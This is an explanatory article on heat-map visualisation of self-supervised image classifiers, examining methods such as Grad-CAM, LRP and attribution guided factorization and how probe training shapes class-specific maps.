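# Visualising the activations of classifiers trained without labels, and what this reveals about their training

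## What is a classifier trained without labels, and what can be visualised in it?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" and "cat". Researchers usually train one on photographs that people have labelled. Self-supervised learning uses no human labels. It trains the network on a task whose answers a program can compute from the pictures themselves, such as predicting how far the program has rotated a photograph. Researchers then reuse most of the network for other tasks, including ordinary classification.

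When a classifier is trained without labels, nobody specifies what it should detect. Visualisation methods can help show what it responds to by turning its activations (the numbers inside the network) into pictures. Most of these methods were developed for classifiers trained with labels, and they are harder to apply to classifiers trained without them than one might expect.

### The labelled classifier

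Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning*, write the ordinary classifier as two functions in a row. An encoder turns the image into a vector of numbers, the representation. A head, usually a single linear layer, turns the representation into class scores, or logits, one per class. The softmax function then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

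$$p(k)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 3, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and horse become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For one image, this loss is $-\log p(y)$, where $y$ is the right label and the only part of the formula that comes from human judgement.

### Four replacements for the label

*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine and colleagues, 2023) describes self-supervised learning in two steps. The first is to create a target for every image, and the second is to train a model to predict that target using ordinary supervised learning. This prediction task is called the pretext task, and training on it is called pretraining. Methods differ in the target they use.

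The simplest classifier trained without labels predicts how far an image has been rotated. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, turned each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network, RotNet, to classify the angle. RotNet has logits and a softmax like any other classifier, but its four classes are angles. People usually photograph things the right way up, so a network that can find a dog's head and detect which way it points can also work out the rotation. Gidaris and colleagues call the task "essentially impossible" without first learning to recognise objects. That seems too strong, since a bright sky along one edge would reveal the angle in many outdoor scenes. They did avoid one other kind of clue by using right-angle turns, which need only flips and transpositions of the pixel grid. Resizing an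 image, by contrast, leaves faint traces that a network could use instead of the content. A feature like this, which solves the training task but is irrelevant to later use, is called a shortcut.

Asano and colleagues take the labels from the network itself. If the labels were learned along with the weights without any constraint, the easiest solution would be to give every image the same label. Their method, SeLa, therefore requires the labels to split the images into equal groups. Training alternates between two steps. With the labels fixed, the network learns to predict them using the usual cross-entropy loss. With the network fixed, an algorithm finds the equal-sized grouping that best agrees with the network's current probabilities. This second step takes about two minutes on ImageNet, the standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

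In *SCAN*, Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2020) first pretrain a network on a different pretext task, then cluster the images. They find each image's 20 nearest neighbours among the representations and train a softmax output to put an image and its neighbours in the same cluster, with a penalty that discourages putting all the images in one cluster. Finally, they retrain the network on its own most confident assignments. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the clusters agree with the human classes for 87.6% of held-out images, against 93.8% for a network trained with labels. Van Gansbeke and colleagues set the number of clusters equal to the number of classes, and after training they use the labels to match the numbered outputs to class names.

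Their results also bear on the choice of pretext task. The same procedure reached 74.3% when it started from rotation prediction. Van Gansbeke and colleagues had expected this, because a network trained to predict a transformation has to keep information about it in the representation, and clustering by content works better without that information.

Ignoring transformations is the explicit aim of methods that match two views of one picture. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, makes two views of every image in a batch by random augmentations: cropping, colour distortion and blur. Given one view, the network must pick out its partner among all the other views in the batch. With $z$ for the network's output on one view, $z^{+}$ for the output on its partner, and sim for cosine similarity,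 the loss is

$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{z'\neq z}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z')/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. This is the softmax again, with similarities in place of logits and a list of "classes" that changes with every batch. At the largest batch size that Chen and colleagues tried, 8,192 images, each pair competes with 16,382 wrong answers. Methods that set right pairs against wrong ones in this way are contrastive.

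Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, do away with the wrong answers. Over a batch, they correlate every output unit on one set of views with every output unit on the other set, and they push the resulting matrix $C$ towards the identity matrix:

$$\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The first term rewards invariance, meaning that an output stays the same when the augmentation changes. The second term stops the units from duplicating one another. Zbontar and colleagues measured the representation with a probe, a small classifier that they trained with labels on top of the frozen encoder. The probe's ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.3% without the second term and to 0.1% without the first.

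*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduces DINO, which also matches views but looks more like classification. A student network sees one crop of a picture and learns to reproduce the softmax output that a teacher network gives for a different crop. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and the teacher receives only large crops while the student receives small ones too. The softmax runs over a fixed set of unnamed outputs. Centring the teacher's scores stops any one output from dominating, and sharpening stops the scores from becoming uniform. Together, these adjustments keep the teacher from giving the same output for every picture. The network is usually a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and passes information between them through attention. An extra vector, the class token,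 gathers information from all the patches. Its name comes from labelled training, but in DINO the token has no connection to any class.

Masked autoencoders have no classification step. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, cut a picture into 196 patches, hide three quarters of them at random, and pass only the remaining 49 through the encoder. A smaller network, the decoder, then fills in the missing pixels, and the loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. They hide so many patches because a single missing patch is easy to guess from its neighbours.

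### The parts, and which of them survive

| Method | Target computed from the data | Output during pretraining | Part that researchers discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotNet | Angle of rotation | Four logits | Rotation classifier |
| SeLa | Equal-sized clusters | One logit per cluster | Clustering head |
| SCAN | Cluster of the nearest neighbours | One probability per cluster | None: the clustering is the product |
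| SimCLR | Partner view | A vector of 128 numbers | Projection head |
| Barlow Twins | Agreement between views | A vector of 8,192 numbers | Projection head |
| DINO | Teacher's output | Unnamed softmax outputs | Projection head |
| Masked autoencoder | Hidden pixels | Pixel values | Decoder |

The encoder, also known as the backbone, is kept in every row. The projection head is a few small layers between the encoder and the loss, and is discarded after training. Chen and colleagues found that a probe does over ten percentage points better on the encoder's output than on the head's. They attribute this to the loss, which trains the head to remove information about whatever the augmentations change. To check this, they added rotation to the augmentations and trained further small networks to predict the angle. These were right 67.6% of the time from the encoder's output and 25.6% from the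 head's, where guessing gives 25%. The head removed much less information about colour. Predictions of whether a picture had been in colour or greyscale were 99.3% accurate from the encoder's output and 97.4% from the head's, where guessing gives 80%.

Something similar happens in methods without a projection head. In a RotNet with four blocks of layers, Gidaris and colleagues trained object classifiers on the features of successive blocks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.06% from the second block but only 61.73% from the fourth, presumably because the late layers had specialised in recognising rotation angles. Kaiming He and colleagues raised the accuracy of a linear probe from 65.5% to 73.5% by deepening the decoder from one block to eight, which left less of the reconstruction to the encoder. The choice of layer therefore matters a good deal when visualising a network. Heat maps of the projection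 head's output and the encoder's output show vectors with different contents, even though both come from the same network.

The word "classifier" is also ambiguous. It can mean the pretext classifier, whose classes are rotation angles; a clustering output, whose classes are groups formed by the training; or a probe, whose classes are human categories added after pretraining. A heat map for "dog" on a SimCLR encoder requires a probe or something similar, because the pretrained network has no output for dogs.

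### How the basic heat maps work

A heat map scores each location in an image by its contribution to one chosen number. For a classifier trained with labels, that number is nearly always a logit. A probability would be harder to interpret, since the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the logit for "cat" has fallen.

Occlusion is the most direct method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over the picture and monitored the classifier's score. The score drops most when the square hides the region that matters most. The method needs no access to the inside of the network, but it is slow. A 64-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image has 441 positions, and each requires a full run of the network. Occlusion can also miss a region that matters if the surroundings are enough to keep the score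 up.

Gradient times input uses calculus instead of running the network many times. The gradient gives the rate at which the chosen number changes as each pixel changes, and the method multiplies this rate by the pixel's value. For a score of $3x_1-2x_2$ with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, the two inputs receive 6 and −2, which add up to the score of 4. A deep network is not linear, so its gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the current image. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis, 2022) notes that the maps tend to be noisy, and that gradients can become very small where the network's response has levelled off.

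Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works further up, at a late convolutional layer. Such a layer consists of channels, each a coarse grid of activations that responds to its own kind of pattern. For a score $y^c$ and channels $A^k$ with $Z$ locations each, Grad-CAM first gives every channel a weight, the average gradient of the score over that channel, and then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero:

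$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

In a layer with two channels and four locations, the gradients of the dog logit might average 0.5 over channel 1 and −0.3 over channel 2, while those of the cat logit might average −0.2 and 0.4.

| Location | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Dog sum | Dog map | Cat sum | Cat map |
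|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 5 | −1.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 10 | −2.0 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The dog map lights up on the left and the cat map on the right, even though the image and its activations are the same, because the class score being explained has changed. A heat map is class-specific if it changes correctly with the class. Gaining this specificity means losing resolution. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was only 14 by 14, and software has to stretch it over the whole picture.

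Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the chosen logit as a stock of "relevance" and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit $i$ divides its relevance $R_i$ among its inputs $x_j$ in proportion to what they contributed, counting only positive inputs and weights in the common version:

$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{x_jw_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{j'}x_{j'}w_{ij'}^{+}}\,R_i$$

A unit with relevance 6 whose inputs contributed 4 and 8 passes relevance of 2 and 4 back to them. This conservation rule keeps the total the same in every layer, so a dog logit of 3 becomes pixel scores that sum to 3. It does not guarantee that the relevance is assigned to the right pixels. *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (Gur, Ali and Wolf, 2021) introduces a method that combines relevance with gradients, and reports that plain LRP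 gives the same picture whichever class it starts from.

Besides the randomisation test, which replaces the trained weights with random ones, two kinds of test are common in this literature. A removal test deletes or adds pixels in the order the heat map ranks them and measures how the output changes. If the map is good and the lowest-ranked pixels are deleted first, the output should stay steady for a long time. A localisation test measures how much of the map falls within the area people have marked as the object. One version, the pointing game, measures how often the map's brightest point falls there.

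### When there is no number to explain

To make any of these heat maps, someone must first choose which number to explain. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that it can be any differentiable activation, not just a class score. In a RotNet it can be the logit for "90 degrees", and in SCAN the score of a cluster. But the part people keep is the encoder, which returns a vector, 2,048 numbers long in the standard SimCLR set-up. None of those numbers is the obvious one to explain, and a single coordinate has no agreed meaning.

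The number therefore has to come from elsewhere. One option is a logit from a probe, though this also reflects what the probe learned from its labels. For contrastive networks, Sammani and colleagues use the similarity score between two images, which gives a heat map for each image because both contribute to the score. Gidaris and colleagues made maps without choosing an output. They raised each activation in a layer to a power and summed the results at each location. They found that their rotation network and one trained with labels were active over roughly the same regions, such as eyes, noses, tails and heads. The comparison is suggestive, but they made it by eye. Such a map shows where activations are large, whichever output they contribute to, so it cannot show the evidence for "90 degrees" in particular.

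These pictures can bear on three separate questions, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

- Which pixels support this output? Heat maps address this directly, once someone has fixed the output.
- What information does the representation hold? A heat map for one output covers only the part of the representation which that output uses. The recovery of rotation angles from SimCLR's encoder is evidence of a more suitable kind, and it involved no picture.
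- How did pretraining produce that representation? One finished network offers little to go on here, because the question concerns what a different training run would have done. Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the colour distortion in SimCLR and watched probe accuracy rise from 59.6% at one eighth of full strength to 63.2% at full strength. Their account of why is that crops of one photograph share a colour distribution, which lets the network match them without attending to content. They put it forward as a conjecture.

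## How can the output of a network's own label-free classifier be explained?

Networks such as SeLa and RotNet have their own logits after pretraining, which an explanation method can use to produce a heat map. Gur and colleagues explained these networks with a method they named attribution guided factorization (AGF). They pointed out that nobody had used an explanation method to check whether networks trained on augmented images ignore local features. As far as they knew, they were the first to apply explanation methods to self-supervised networks.

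That claim needs some qualification, because Gidaris and colleagues had published activation maps of RotNet three years earlier, though without choosing an output to explain. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019) had converted k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a set number of centres, into a neural network, so that relevance propagation could trace a cluster assignment back to the input. Gur and colleagues went further by explaining a chosen output of self-supervised image networks, pixel by pixel. But they designed AGF mainly for classifiers trained with labels, and its behaviour on those classifiers affects how much to trust it on networks trained without labels.

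### Saliency bias

A class-specific heat map for "cat" should highlight the cat even when the network's top class is "dog". Gur and colleagues tested this on a classifier trained with labels, using pictures with two clearly visible objects and making a heat map for each object's class. Grad-CAM's heat maps separated the objects, but LRP's did not.

Gur and colleagues describe a problem they call saliency bias, in which the parts of a picture that activate the network most strongly appear in the heat map whichever class it is supposed to explain. Many heat-map formulas multiply by the activations, so in a map meant to explain "cat", a large activation on a dog can swamp a small but relevant one on the cat. The researchers suggest that the same bias explains why heat maps look like edge-detector output and hardly change when someone randomises the network's weights, which is a well-known criticism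 of them.

They also distinguish the pixels that most affect a classification from those that the network identifies as belonging to the class. In a photograph of a monkey in a cage, the bars might raise the score for "monkey" without being part of the monkey. AGF is meant to find the pixels that belong to the class.

### How AGF builds a map

AGF runs the image through the network once, then passes both relevance, as in LRP, and ordinary gradients back from the output to the image, layer by layer.

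The starting point matters because the top class would otherwise dominate. For a target class $t$ with logit $y_t$, AGF replaces every logit $y_k$ with a score that depends on how close it is to the target's, and applies a softmax:

$$v_k=y_t\exp\left(-\frac12\left(\frac{y_k-y_t}{\max_j|y_j-y_t|}\right)^2\right),\qquad \hat y=\mathrm{softmax}(v)$$

With the earlier logits of 3, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and horse, and "cat" as the target, the new scores are 0.61, 1 and 0.88. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.26, 0.39 and 0.35. Cat now has the highest probability, up from 0.11 with the original logits. The formula works only if the target logit is positive, because a negative one would rank the target last. AGF then multiplies the input of the final layer by the gradient of $\hat y_t$ to get the initial class attribution.

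At each layer below, AGF divides the incoming relevance among the inputs in two ways. One share, $C$, is proportional to the absolute size of each input times its weight. The other, $A$, is proportional to the absolute size of the weight alone. Suppose a unit with relevance 6 has inputs of 2 and 1, with weights of 2 and −4. Their contributions are 4 and −4, so $C$ gives each input 3, while $A$ gives them 2 and 4. LRP's positive-only rule would give all 6 to the first input. Gur and colleagues include $A$ because early layers respond to edges and texture, and a share that doesn't depend on the activations is less sensitive to those features.

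AGF then factorizes the layer's values. It first applies a sigmoid to them and treats each location as a vector with one entry per channel. It uses the sign of $C$ to sort the locations into a provisional foreground and background. It then averages the vectors in each group and uses least squares to fit each location's vector as a weighted sum of the two averages. Finally, it sets any negative weights to zero and scores each location by subtracting its background weight from its foreground weight.

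With two channels, the foreground average might be (0.7, 0.5) and the background average (0.5, 0.7). A location with values (0.65, 0.55) is then three quarters foreground and one quarter background, and scores 0.5. It gets this score even if $C$ had put it in the background, so the factorization can correct the provisional partition. AGF applies the factorization to the activations, giving $F_x$, and to their gradients, giving $F_{\nabla x}$, and keeps only the positive scores.

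A further term, $M$, multiplies each activation by its gradient, averages over the channels and again keeps the positive part. AGF combines everything except $C$ into a residual:

$$r=A+F_{\nabla x}+\frac{F_x+M}{1+e^{-C}}$$

AGF uses the fraction to correct for saliency bias. $F_x$ and $M$ both depend on the activations, so they bring in strongly activated regions whether or not these belong to the target class. Dividing by $1+e^{-C}$ shrinks both terms where the relevance is negative. A location with $C=2$ keeps 88% of the two terms, and one with $C=-2$ keeps 12%.

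Adding the residual would change the total relevance, so AGF subtracts the average residual from every unit with a non-zero $C$. If three units have $C=(2,1,1)$ and $r=(5,1,0)$, the average residual is 2 and the result is $(5,0,-1)$. The total is still 4, but one unit now has negative relevance. AGF uses this shift to separate evidence for the class from everything else. It then passes the result to the next layer down as incoming relevance, and repeats the process until it reaches the pixels. The fully connected layers near the output follow a simpler rule. The one next to the convolutional layers uses $M$ as the residual, and the others use no residual.

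### Does saliency bias explain the improvement?

On VGG-19, a convolutional network trained with labels, AGF did best in the removal test. Gur and colleagues masked the lowest-ranked pixels first and measured the area under the accuracy curve, so higher scores are better. For the network's predicted class, AGF scored 38.9, RAP (an earlier relevance method) scored 38.7, and Grad-CAM scored 37.8. For the correct class, AGF scored 40.0, Grad-CAM 39.4, and RAP 38.7. RAP's score did not change, which fits Gur and colleagues' finding that it produces the same map whichever class it starts from.

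However, the test is a weak guide to class-specificity, because a score for the predicted class cannot show whether the map would have changed for a different class. When Gur and colleagues removed the whole residual and propagated $C$ alone, the score fell only from 38.9 to 38.2. Removing just the correction for saliency bias lowered it more, to 37.5, and removing just $A$ lowered it to 34.6. The terms evidently depend on one another, so it is hard to draw a clear conclusion about the bias from these numbers.

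Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, offer a rival explanation of why relevance maps ignore the class, tracing it to the arithmetic of passing relevance through many layers. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other one. After one layer, the split is 60:40 if all the relevance started on the "dog" side and 40:60 if it started on the "cat" side. After five layers, the splits are 50.02:49.98 and 49.98:50.02. The map is now almost the same for both classes, and no activation had to be especially large.

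Sixt and colleagues prove this more generally. Under mild conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries converges to a matrix of rank 1, so every starting vector produces a multiple of the same map. They conclude that negative relevance is crucial for preventing this convergence. In VGG-16, a smaller relative of VGG-19, they found almost identical LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

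*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) argues instead that rules such as LRP's discard negative terms on the backward pass, and that what remains tends to line up with the input image. The paper proves that in a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, the resulting attribution map approximates the image itself. A map can therefore have sharp, recognisable outlines even when the network has learned nothing.

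AGF's share $C$ uses only absolute values, so it is also at risk of the convergence that Sixt and colleagues describe. The other terms reintroduce gradient information about the target class at every layer, and the shift creates negative relevance. Both would counteract the convergence, so AGF could work well even if saliency bias were not the main problem. Its success is evidence that combining relevance with gradients helps, but it is only weak evidence about which diagnosis is right.

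### Subtracting the nearest neighbour

To emphasise what is unique to an image, Gur and colleagues first find its nearest neighbour in representation space among a collection of images. They subtract the neighbour's representation from the image's and pass the difference through the self-supervised network's own classifier. They then use AGF to explain the highest-scoring class. A simpler option would be to explain the top logit for the image itself.

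Their main text has a slightly different recipe, in which they subtract the neighbour's logits from the image's logits. For a linear classifier $h(x)=Wx+b$, with $x$ for the image's representation and $n$ for the neighbour's, the two recipes give

$$h(x)-h(n)=W(x-n),\qquad h(x-n)=W(x-n)+b$$

The two recipes differ only by the bias $b$, a constant that the classifier adds to each class score, so they can choose different classes only if the classifier has a bias. If $x$ and $n$ are very close, $W(x-n)$ is nearly zero and the second recipe returns the class with the largest bias, whatever the picture shows.

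A more serious problem is that, under either recipe, the subtraction can make the procedure explain a different class from the one the network assigns. Suppose that the image's representation is (3, 2), its neighbour's is (3, 1), and the classifier returns its input unchanged as two logits. The network assigns the image to class 1, since 3 is greater than 2. The difference is (0, 1), so the procedure explains class 2. The image and its neighbour both have strong evidence for class 1, and the subtraction cancels it.

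So the map can explain a class that the network did not choose. Gur and colleagues do not report how often this happens. It may be common in SCAN, because Van Gansbeke and colleagues train the network to put an image and its nearest neighbours in the same cluster. The better this training works, the more of the evidence for the chosen cluster a neighbour is likely to share. What remains after the subtraction may fairly show how the image differs from a similar one, but someone looking at the heat map would probably take it to show why the network chose its cluster.

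The map doesn't cleanly show how the picture differs from its neighbour either. In the algorithm as written, AGF receives the logits of the difference but the activations of the original picture. The neighbour influences which class AGF explains and the initial relevance, but it does not remove shared features from the layers below, so the map can still highlight a region that appears in both pictures.

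### What the removal test found

Gur and colleagues tested the procedure on SeLa- and SCAN-pretrained networks with the ResNet-50 architecture, a standard convolutional design. They masked the lowest-ranked pixels first, as before, but used the network's self-supervised class instead of an ImageNet class. They also tried adding the neighbour instead of subtracting it, and tried leaving it out.

| Network | Heat-map method | Neighbour subtracted | Neighbour added | No neighbour |
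|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | AGF | 42.4 | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| Trained with labels | RAP | 41.6 | 41.2 | 40.0 |
| SeLa | AGF | 37.8 | 37.4 | 36.9 |
| SeLa | RAP | 37.2 | 36.3 | 34.5 |
| SCAN | AGF | 38.1 | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| SCAN | RAP | 37.4 | 36.8 | 34.8 |

AGF beats RAP in every comparison, and subtracting the neighbour always gives the best score. The gains from subtraction are reported without error bars and are small for AGF, about one point, but they appear consistently across three networks and two heat-map methods.

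Adding the neighbour produces more than half of the improvement in every row, including 0.9 of the 1.1 points for AGF on SCAN. This is surprising, because adding a similar picture should strengthen what the two have in common, which is the opposite of emphasising what is unique. Isolating the picture's unique features therefore can't fully explain why the neighbour helps. Perhaps it helps by changing the scale of the logits, and with it the starting relevance, but Gur and colleagues do not investigate this.

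The gap between 42.4 and 37.8 also does not show that SeLa's maps are worse than the labelled network's, because the score depends on how readily a network changes its answer when pixels are removed, as well as on how well the map ranks them. SeLa has far more classes to switch between. Asano and colleagues used 3,000 clusters in their main ImageNet experiments, and their most accurate ResNet-50 had ten heads with 3,000 clusters each. They added heads because one set of pictures can be grouped in many equally good ways, for example by colour, size or viewpoint. A network with ten heads gives ten answers for every picture, and a heat map explains only one of them. Gur and colleagues do not specify which version they used.

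### Have these networks learned semantic segmentation?

Semantic segmentation means labelling every pixel with the class of the object it belongs to. Gur and colleagues conclude that self-supervised networks "implicitly learn semantic segmentation information". They base this on a comparison of heat maps with outlines that people drew around the objects in 4,276 ImageNet pictures.

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the map puts on the correct side of the object's outline, after a cutoff divides the map into two regions. Average precision measures how well the map ranks object pixels above background pixels, without needing a single cutoff. For SeLa and SCAN, AGF beat the other heat-map methods on both measures. For RotNet, its average precision was considerably better and its pixel accuracy slightly lower.

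These results address the worry that Gur and colleagues started with. If the networks relied on, say, the overall colour of a picture, the maps would probably spread over the whole frame, but they tend to fall on the object. The word "semantic" is harder to justify, because the outlines only separate an object from its background, and a map can match them without any information about what the object is.

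Their own results for labelled networks show that the test depends little on class. On the same pictures, plain LRP, which ignores the class, reached a pixel accuracy of 74.9% and an average precision of 69.9%. Contrastive LRP, which makes the result class-specific by subtracting the map for all the other classes, reached only 53.3% and 54.6%. Such scores also depend on the layer that the method explains. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found that quite different methods can localise about equally well at the same layer.

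Gur and colleagues do not report running the procedure on an untrained network, which would be a useful control. If Zheng and colleagues' result carries over to AGF, some of the agreement with the outlines could come from the picture and the propagation rule, and only the rest would be evidence of learning.

Clusters also do not always correspond to objects. Van Gansbeke and colleagues found that SCAN's ImageNet clusters mostly group similar things, but the failures include clusters such as "animals in cages" and "white fences". A correct explanation of the fence cluster should highlight the fence. If the outline used for scoring surrounds a dog behind the fence, a map that correctly explains the network will get a low score.

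### Which classifier did each heat map explain?

Of the three networks, only SeLa is a good example of a classifier that pretraining produced without labels. Clustering is its pretext task, and AGF explains the same logits that the network learned to predict during pretraining.

SCAN also learns its clusters without labels, but it does so after its pretext task. On ImageNet, Van Gansbeke and colleagues pretrained the encoder with MoCo, a contrastive method related to SimCLR. They then froze the encoder, trained ten linear clustering heads on it, and kept the head with the lowest loss for the final retraining. A heat map of a SCAN logit therefore explains a clustering output rather than success at MoCo's task of matching views.

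Gur and colleagues group RotNet with "completely unsupervised" methods in their main text, but according to the appendix, the RotNet experiments used linear classifiers that they trained with labels on the network's layers. The heat maps therefore explain these classifiers' predictions of human-labelled categories, not the network's own predictions of rotation angles. RotNet is also missing from the removal test. Nobody appears to have explained the four rotation logits, which would have been the most direct way to study what the network learned from the pretext task.

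The network came from *A Critical Analysis of Self-Supervision* (Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2019). It is an AlexNet, an older design with five convolutional layers. Gur and colleagues attached a labelled classifier after each layer and made a map from each. Maps from early layers showed edge-like patterns, while maps from later layers showed more complicated patterns and matched the object outlines more closely. Gur and colleagues say this is consistent with the accuracy of the labelled classifiers, which they say also improves from layer to layer.

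The published accuracies don't quite match that description. Asano and colleagues measured 18.8%, 31.7%, 38.7%, 38.2% and 36.5% on ImageNet for the five layers. Accuracy peaks at the third layer and then declines slightly, while the segmentation scores keep rising, apparently because the maps cover more of the object. One possible reason is that units in deeper layers respond to larger areas of the picture, which would help a map cover an object whether or not the layer holds more information about its class.

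The early maps also probably reveal less about pretraining than the later ones do. In the same study, Asano and colleagues trained a RotNet on a single large photograph, which they cropped and distorted to produce over a million training images. Classifiers on its first two layers reached 19.9% and 30.2% accuracy, almost the same as after training on all of ImageNet. On the fifth layer, accuracy was 21.9%, against 36.5% for the full dataset. Edge-like patterns in the early maps are therefore probably common to networks with very different training.

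A heat map of the rotation logits could have tested whether the network relies on objects, as Gidaris and colleagues argued, or on simpler cues. In the single-photograph experiment, Asano and colleagues found that a photograph worked better than a drawing as the sole source of training images, and inferred that light and shadow in small patches can indicate which way is up. A map for "90 degrees" might highlight a dog's head or the shading of a wall, and comparing maps across many pictures would give some indication of which cue the network uses.

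SeLa is therefore the only one of the three whose maps explain a pretext output, and even there, using the neighbour can shift the explanation to another cluster. The clearest result comes from AGF without the neighbour, which Gur and colleagues treat as a baseline. It scored 36.9 against RAP's 34.5, which shows that AGF can find many of the pixels that keep a picture in its cluster.

A heat map can't explain why that cluster exists, because it covers one picture after SeLa has finished grouping over a million. Asano and colleagues took the final labels from a SeLa-trained AlexNet and used them to train a new AlexNet from scratch with ordinary supervised learning. The new network's probe accuracy was 46.5%, compared with 46.7% for the original, and they concluded that the quality of the representation depends only on the final labels. Explaining what pretraining did would therefore require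 knowing how SeLa arrived at those labels.

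## How much of a class heat map comes from the classifier added after pretraining?

A heat map for "dog" from a SimCLR or DINO encoder needs a probe, usually a single linear layer. On a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, this layer holds only about 8% of the network's weights, but the heat map depends on how it is trained as well as on the encoder. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) kept the encoder fixed and changed only how they trained the probe, and the heat maps changed a great deal.

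### One encoder, two probes

The encoders came from five kinds of pretraining, three of them self-supervised (MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO). MoCo v2 is a later version of the contrastive method that SCAN starts from. BYOL trains a network to predict the output that a slowly updated copy of itself gives for another view of the picture. CLIP learns to match photographs with their captions, so people supply its training signal, though not as class labels. The fifth kind is ordinary supervised training on class labels.

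On each encoder, they trained one probe with the usual cross-entropy loss and another with binary cross-entropy. Binary cross-entropy treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. It converts each logit $z_k$ into its own probability, $\sigma(z_k)=1/(1+e^{-z_k})$, without reference to the other logits. With $t_k=1$ for the right class and 0 for the rest, the loss for one picture is

$$-\sum_k\big[t_k\log\sigma(z_k)+(1-t_k)\log(1-\sigma(z_k))\big]$$

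They then made heat maps with a range of methods, including LRP, Grad-CAM and gradient times input, and scored them mainly with the grid pointing game. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, describe how this test works. The researcher arranges pictures of different classes in an $n\times n$ grid, runs the network on the whole grid, and makes a heat map for the class of one picture. The score is the share of the positive attribution that falls in that picture's cell:

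$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in\text{cell }i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{\text{all }p}A^+(p)}$$

where $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution at pixel $p$. Unlike the tests against object outlines in the previous section, this one depends on class, because every cell contains an object and only one of them is right.

Gairola and colleagues used grids of nine pictures, so a map spread evenly over the grid scores about 11%. A map that stays the same whichever class it explains also averages about 11%, because the shares of the map in the nine cells add up to one. Plain LRP, which Gur and colleagues criticised for ignoring the class, would therefore score at chance.

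### Why cross-entropy leaves the map undetermined

Let $h$ be the representation of a picture and $w_k$ the probe's weights for class $k$, so that the logit is $z_k=w_k\cdot h$. Now add the same vector $v$ to the weights of every class. Every logit changes by the same amount, $v\cdot h$, and the softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{w_k\cdot h+v\cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h+v\cdot h}}=\frac{e^{v\cdot h}\,e^{w_k\cdot h}}{e^{v\cdot h}\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h}}=\frac{e^{w_k\cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h}}$$

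Adding the same vector $v$ to every class's weights doesn't change the probabilities or the cross-entropy loss for any picture. But it changes the contribution of feature $i$ to the logit for class $k$ from $w_{ki}h_i$ to $(w_{ki}+v_i)h_i$, and $v_i$ can be any number.

Suppose the activation is (1, 1) and the class weights are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The logits are 2 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Adding (−3, 3) to both sets of weights produces (−1, 3) and (−3, 4).

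| | Class 1 contributions | Class 1 logit | Class 2 contributions | Class 2 logit | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | (2, 0) | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| After adding (−3, 3) | (−1, 3) | 2 | (−3, 4) | 1 | 0.73 |

If feature 1 responds to a dog on the left of the picture and feature 2 to a cat on the right, the new weights move the evidence for class 1 from the dog to the cat. LRP's positive-only rule would assign all the relevance to feature 1 with the original weights and all of it to feature 2 with the new ones.

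For this activation, the logits happen to stay the same too, but with an activation of (2, 1), they fall from 4 and 1 to 1 and −2. The softmax probability of class 1 stays at 0.95, while its sigmoid probability drops from 0.98 to 0.73, so binary cross-entropy would penalise the change. Once the training pictures are varied enough, binary cross-entropy rules out this kind of shift.

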